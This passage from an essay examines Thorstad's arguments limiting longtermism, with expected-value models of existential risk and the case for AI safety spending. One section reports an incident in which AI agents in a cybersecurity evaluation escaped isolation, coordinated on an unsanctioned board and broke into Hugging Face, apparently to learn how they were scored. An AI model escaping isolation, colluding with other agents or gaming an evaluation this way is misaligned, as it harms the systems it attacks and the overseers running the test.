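| 10¹⁶ | $42 | $36,000 |
| 10¹⁸ | $0.42 | $360 |
| 10²⁴ | far below a cent | far below a cent |

The comparison is rough because the calculations cover asteroids of different sizes and rest on different assumptions. But for the newer spending to match a charity that saves a life for $5,000, there must be about 7 × 10¹⁶ future lives, and twice that many to satisfy Trammell's premise. Greaves and Tarsney's low estimate of 10¹⁶ falls short of both thresholds, while the 10²⁴ in Harris's summary far exceeds them. Whether longtermism is true of an ordinary donation therefore depends much more on how large one expects the future to be than it did for the decision facing Congress.

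David T also argued that a high near-term risk from AI makes asteroid monitoring less valuable, because humanity may not survive to enjoy the benefit, or AI may make present telescopes irrelevant within about three decades. If the chance of surviving AI is 50% and monitoring matters for only 30 of the next 100 years, the expected benefit falls to 15% of its former size. This reduction would be decisive at 10¹⁷ lives but would make no difference at 10²⁴. A larger reduction would require risks that continue century after century.

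Trammell accepted that David T's objections reasonably challenged the premise, but noted that Thorstad does not make them in his paper. In an earlier draft, Thorstad agreed with Trammell's conclusion, arguing that swamping ASL may well be true of "cause-neutral" philanthropy today, in which the donor is willing to support any cause. In later versions, he makes the concession only for the decision Congress faced in the 1990s, and he gives no argument against extending it to a present-day donor who could fund asteroid monitoring.

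### Choices within one cause

In the earlier draft, Thorstad placed the limit on longtermism elsewhere. He defended a "rarity thesis", that the vast majority of options people face are not swamping longtermist options, and used it to pose an "area challenge" to longtermism about choices within a single cause. His example in the talk is a choice between two programs that treat children for parasitic worms. Asteroid detection affects the far future mainly by changing the risk of extinction, and is much more likely to help than to do comparable harm. Deworming could affect the future in countless ways. It might improve the health of a region that later speeds up spaceflight, or of one that slows it down. Even GiveWell, whose staff he describes as quite sympathetic to longtermism, does not try to forecast effects centuries ahead when it evaluates such programs.

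Trammell's argument applies here only if asteroid monitoring is among the options, and that depends on how one describes the choice. A foundation that can legally spend money only on deworming lacks the asteroid option, but a donor who prefers to fund deworming could still fund asteroid monitoring instead. Greaves and Tarsney give the clearer case of a transport minister who cannot give the transport budget to AI safety research because other parts of the government, or the courts, would block it.

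The scope of longtermism also depends on how one counts decisions. The 2019 version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* begins with Shivani, a philanthropist with $10,000 who will consider any project that might improve the world. Suppose she first chooses a cause and then makes twenty smaller choices among charities within it. If the far future settles only the choice of cause, longtermism is true of just one decision in 21, but its scope is wide if decisions are weighted by the money at stake, because that one determines where all the money goes. Thorstad defines scope as a class of decisions, which leaves open which measure to use, and much of his disagreement with Trammell depends on which one a reader has in mind.

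### From donations to breakfast

If longtermism governs where people give their money, it may also govern choices that affect how much they have to give. Thorstad considers someone who could eat a cheaper cereal and donate the savings to an organization that works on existential risk. This is largely a decision about where a dollar should go, and Trammell's argument would apply to it. But most people will not donate what they save on cereal, and for them any effect on the far future is much less direct.

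Greaves and Tarsney describe two ways of extending longtermism to such choices. One is the appeal to astronomical stakes, on which the future is so vast that almost any change in the probability of an existential catastrophe outweighs everything in the short term. The other is the "many levers" argument, which they credit to Owen Cotton-Barratt. Economic growth, population, education and norms of tolerance all probably make some difference to the expected value of the far future, and nearly every choice affects at least one of them. For example, a nutritious breakfast might raise growth very slightly by making someone more productive at work.

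Both arguments depend on how large the stakes are. Suppose a dollar spent directly on reducing existential risk does 100 times as much good as the breakfast pleasure at stake in choosing a cereal, and choosing a cheaper cereal has a millionth of that dollar's effect. The long-term effect of the choice is then a ten-thousandth of the short-term one, and the eater can ignore it. If the dollar instead does 10¹² times as much good as the pleasure at stake, the long-term effect is a million times larger than the short-term one. Greaves and Tarsney think informed people could reasonably hold views near either end of this range, and they call the case for extending longtermism to everyday choices "suggestive but inconclusive".

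Thorstad answers that work on existential risk may not have astronomical value, and that rapid diminution and washing out also apply to the levers. Washing out alone would not be enough because, as Greaves and Tarsney point out, the reasons for thinking faster growth good or bad in the long run are unlikely to balance exactly. But in the same paper they suggest a principle that favors Thorstad: people might start out fairly confident that any given choice has only an extremely small effect on humanity's long-term prospects, and revise that view very little when the evidence is ambiguous. Evidence about the long-term effects of breakfast is very ambiguous. An extremely small effect is still not zero, though, and whether it is small enough depends on how much good the best direct work on existential risk can do.

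## What the argument means for giving priority to AI risk

Many longtermists now think the best direct work on existential risk is work on AI. In the discussion he started in May 2025, Mathers observed that 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, had in effect made AI risk its only cause, partly because of longtermist arguments. He also thought that Open Philanthropy, a large funder, was spending a lot on projects that are arguably among the best uses of money only if longtermism is true. But he allowed that AI safety work might be worth its cost just for the present lives it could save. Thorstad's argument threatens the longtermist reason for working on AI much more than the reason based on present lives.

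### How the three factors apply to AI

Thorstad expects rapid diminution in much of this work, partly because of a dilemma. If existential risk is high, preventing one catastrophe does limited good, because another is likely to follow. If the risk is low, a coming catastrophe will be hard to identify and prevent. He also thinks the AI industry is too large and well funded for even rich philanthropists to steer. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and time, put at least $30 million into OpenAI in the hope of making the industry more careful. Longtermists increasingly doubted the company's commitment to safety, and when they complained in late 2023, they lost their places on its board.

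OpenAI is also one of Thorstad's examples of washing out. The investment may have helped build a company that will develop dangerous systems, and the boardroom dispute may have cost longtermists influence in the technology industry. Longtermists also lobbied for limits on US exports of computing chips to China, which may have worsened relations between the two countries. Thorstad adds that there is much less evidence about rogue AI than about asteroids, so the effects of any intervention are harder to forecast.

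The OpenAI example is better evidence for washing out than for rapid diminution. If $30 million helped to create a dangerous company, donors can have large effects on the industry, though not always the ones they want. If the money made little difference, it cannot have done much harm. But such examples don't show that good and bad effects cancel. Chip controls might make war more likely and still reduce existential risk overall, and Thorstad doesn't estimate either effect.

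Thorstad's use of option unawareness is less convincing. Longtermists know that they can fund AI safety research. Thorstad says that many critics doubt both the risk and the proposed remedies, but this is a reason to question the option's value and doesn't show that longtermists failed to think of it.

Thorstad says he has not tried to conclusively refute the case for reducing existential risk. He wants longtermists to show, for each proposal, that the three factors are absent or that the proposal is good enough to overcome them. The low-risk side of his dilemma has at least one exception, because asteroid impacts are unlikely but can be identified in advance. The high-risk side depends on a model from another of his papers.

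### Why high risk can make prevention less valuable

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad starts from a simple model that he credits to the philosopher Toby Ord. Each century of human life has the same value v, and each century brings the same probability r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r) / r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

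Now suppose that someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival is worth the present century plus the expected future, which together come to v / r. So

value of the reduction = (f × r) × (v / r) = f × v

Because the risk r cancels out, a 10% cut is worth 0.1v whether it lowers the risk from 20% to 18% or from 2% to 1.8%. A cut of one percentage point is worth less when the starting risk is higher, at 0.05v for a risk of 20% compared with 0.5v for a risk of 2%. In this model, a higher risk never makes prevention more important, although people often assume it does.

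Thorstad then makes the model more favorable to longtermism. If the value of each century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth 0.5v. If value grows with the square of that number, the cut is worth 4.5v, and if it grows with the cube, 60.5v. Without growth, even a 10% cut in the risk of every future century is worth only about 0.56v. Growth matters far more when risk is low. If value grows with the square and the risk is 0.2%, the 10% cut is worth almost 50,000v.

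His *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, which Harris summarized, applies similar reasoning to published estimates. Thorstad argues that researchers often confuse the risk in one century with total risk over a very long period, ignore risks that the intervention doesn't affect, and assume that populations will grow as large as resources allow. The first error can be severe. To have even a 1% chance of surviving a million years, humanity would need an average risk below 0.05% per century. Anyone who estimates that a program raises the chance of surviving that long by one percentage point is therefore assuming very low risk in thousands of centuries that the program may never affect.

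A constant extinction risk can still allow a long expected future if nobody knows how high the risk is. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, notes that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought a standard figure of 0.1% per year was at least ten times too high. The expected future lasts 1,000 years at 0.1% and 10,000 years at 0.01%, so someone who finds the two rates equally credible should expect 5,500 years. That is what a constant risk of about 0.018% per year would give, a rate much closer to the lower of the two.

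### Whether the period of high risk could end

Thorstad thinks the best reply to his model is the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level and stay there if humanity survives this period. If this is right, reducing risk today protects a long and safe future. The table gives the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk when the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period.

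| Length of dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2v | 20v | 200v |
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

(*High risk, low reward* mistakenly gives 160v in its text for a later risk of 0.1%. The paper's own table and formula give 16v.)

The period of high risk must be short because humanity has to survive all of it. At a 20% risk per century, the chance of surviving 50 centuries is about one in 70,000, so reducing the risk in the first century barely raises the chance of reaching safety.

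The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell objects that Thorstad concludes too much from the arguments for this hypothesis being inconclusive. Suppose someone gives a 1% credence to a single century of danger followed by a risk of 0.01%, and 99% to constant risk. The 10% cut is then worth 0.01 × 200v + 0.99 × 0.1v, or about 2.1v. That is 21 times its value under constant risk, and nearly all of it comes from a hypothesis the person thinks is probably false. The credence would have to fall below one in 2,000 before the hypothesis contributed less than the constant-risk model. Chappell is right that a hypothesis can't be set aside just because it is probably false. But 2.1v is not astronomical, and the largest published estimates also require enormous growth in population or wellbeing.

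Thorstad replied in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) that people need evidence before they assign even 1% to such a claim. In the versions behind the largest estimates, risk is now 10–20% per century, will fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and will then stay low for perhaps a million or a billion years. Anyone can invent equally dramatic futures, and most of them must have tiny probabilities because they exclude one another. His example is a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He also warned that each appeal to a small probability lowers the expected value. If the 2.1v in the earlier example depends on an intervention that has only a 1% chance of working as described, the expected value falls to about 0.02v.

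Chappell answered that he was explaining how expected value works, not trying to prove that 1% is the right figure. He finds lasting safety far more credible than the carols, and thinks the researcher Carl Shulman makes a reasonably plausible case that safety would last if humanity survives the next few centuries. David Mathers gave the best reason for treating the two futures differently: people generally want to avoid disasters, so they will probably keep trying to reduce existential risk, while hardly anyone wants endless carols. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, also finds it very hard to justify giving almost no probability to a future with near-zero risk. These replies make a negligible credence look unreasonable, but they don't establish a particular number.

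Thorstad considers three ways the danger might end: humanity could become wiser, grow richer or settle other planets. Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan hoped for greater wisdom, but Thorstad finds no way this would reduce risk enough. Political unity, for example, would give decision-makers a reason to protect everyone, but some countries already have at least 5% of the world's population, so unity would make safety at most 20 times as important to their governments. In a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, societies spend more on safety as they grow richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis. But consumption drives the risk in that model, while the risks that worry longtermists most come from new technology, and countries may underspend on safety that benefits the whole world. Settling other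 planets would mainly protect against natural disasters, which Ord thinks are a very small part of total risk.

*High risk, low reward* leaves out the possibility that matters most for AI, which is that advanced AI might end the dangerous period. Thorstad sets this argument aside in a footnote because it raises too many questions for one paper. Chappell makes the argument in *x-risk agnosticism*, where he suggests that a safely aligned AI (one that reliably acts as people intend) might improve defenses more than weapons and use universal surveillance to stop threats. He reports that Thorstad has called this idea "gag-inducingly counterintuitive", but he thinks it deserves some credence, though it is speculative.

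AI differs from many other risks in a way that favors Chappell. Humanity may have to survive the building of its first superintelligent systems only once, rather than face the same danger every century. But later AI systems and engineered diseases could still cause extinction, so the first systems would have to protect people from those as well. A system powerful enough to do so for a million years might also keep a tyrant in power, as *Beyond Existential Risk* warns. The more firmly AI can fix the future in place, the more the future's value depends on whether the first arrangement is good, which is hard to predict.

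### What recent incidents add

When Thorstad described rogue AI as a speculative risk, he had little direct evidence to consider. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the break-in and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main aim seems to have been to find out how the evaluation was scored.

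This is strong evidence that AI agents can cooperate in harmful acts that nobody asked for, so it weakens the objection that AI risk is mere speculation. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, which would require agents to do far greater damage and people to fail to stop them.

The break-in is even weaker evidence that any particular grant or law will improve the far future. Researchers can use such incidents to test whether a monitoring system detects agents that break out of an evaluation. But a reliable monitor might encourage companies to deploy more powerful systems sooner. Estimating its long-term value requires knowing how it changes the total risk, whether that change lasts, and what kind of future follows. Evidence of misbehavior has grown much faster than evidence on those questions, so the washing-out argument still applies to many interventions, even if the danger is now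 much easier to believe.

### The case from people alive today

Reducing AI risk can be a priority even if the far future counts for nothing. Suppose that a $100 million program lowers the chance of extinction this century by one in 100,000. With eight billion people alive, it saves 80,000 present lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. That is a quarter of the $5,000 benchmark for saving a life through global health charities. If the program lowers the chance by only one in a million, it saves 8,000 lives at $12,500 each, and the health charities do better. It matches them at one in 400,000. (The calculation assumes that the catastrophe would come soon. An extinction in the 2090s would kill far fewer of the people alive today.)

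The less favorable figure matches an estimate by Greaves and MacAskill. In a passage that *Epistemics (Part 10)* quotes, they suggest one in 100,000 as a lower bound on a plausible credence that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent an existential catastrophe from AI, or one in a million for each $100 million. They offer this as a reasonable judgment, not a measured effect. At that rate, the benefit to people alive today would not be enough to justify the spending.

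Adding even the short future in Thorstad's model changes this result. At a constant risk of 20% per century, preventing extinction now preserves five centuries of human life in expectation, including the present one. If the population stays at eight billion, that is 4 × 10¹² years of life. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million then saves four million years of life in expectation, and each year costs $25. Tarsney's figures for public health imply $100 per year of healthy life, so the AI program does four times as much good per dollar. Four fifths of its benefit comes after this century, which would make it a swamping option for a donor choosing between the two.

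The comparison would be weaker if the population shrank, and it would fail if the program were ineffective. But the calculation doesn't assume a time of perils or an astronomical number of future people. So even if constant high risk keeps the value of AI safety work far below astronomical levels, that value can still far exceed short-term benefits. This weakens the high-risk side of Thorstad's dilemma as an argument about scope, although that side still counts against extending longtermism to everyday decisions such as what to eat for breakfast.

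Governments can justify spending on much smaller reductions in risk than donors can, because they put a much higher dollar value on their own citizens' lives. US agencies typically use about $10 million per life. At that value, a $100 million program would break even if it saved ten Americans in expectation, which takes a risk reduction of about one in 34 million. Shulman and Elliott Thornley defend this approach in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, arguing that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can support large spending against existential risk without giving any weight to future generations, as Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*

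Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, reaches a similar conclusion about AI. He considers a one-time extinction risk of 1% at the end of ten years. He assumes that spending can eliminate at most half of this risk, and that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of that preventable part. If each life is valued at $10 million and future generations are given no weight, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best share is 8.3%.

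Jones also ran ten million simulations, drawing the initial risk from between zero and 2% and varying how much of it spending could remove. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, usually because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. In his main case, the best amount would fall to zero if spending were a fifth as effective.

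The risk he assumes is lower than the median estimate of 5% or 10%, depending on the question, that AI researchers gave in the survey he cites. His assumptions about what money can achieve are much harder to check. He chose a wide range of values for the effectiveness of spending instead of estimating it from past programs. Someone who agrees with Thorstad that outsiders can hardly influence the AI industry would expect values near the bottom of that range. The results give a strong reason to look for effective safety measures, but they do not identify any.

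The benefit to people alive today can justify AI work that might prevent mass deaths in the next few decades, such as controls on dangerous agents, protection against AI-assisted biological attacks and research on aligning the systems that companies are about to build. This work need not focus on extinction, because a disaster that killed 99% of people would be almost as bad for those alive today as one that killed everyone. Spending much more to save the last 1%, or preparing for dangers that will arise after today's people have died, still has to be justified by benefits to the far future. So does most work on how later generations will divide up space or whether they will create digital minds.

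Thorstad wants people to spend more time and money on today's most pressing problems, and a near-term AI disaster could be one of them. *High risk, low reward* accepts that some efforts to reduce existential risk may be cost-effective even if only the benefits to living people count. His arguments about the length of the future do little to weaken the case for those efforts. A donor who cares only about people alive now would still need reason to believe that $100 million can lower the risk of extinction by at least one in 400,000, which nobody can measure directly.
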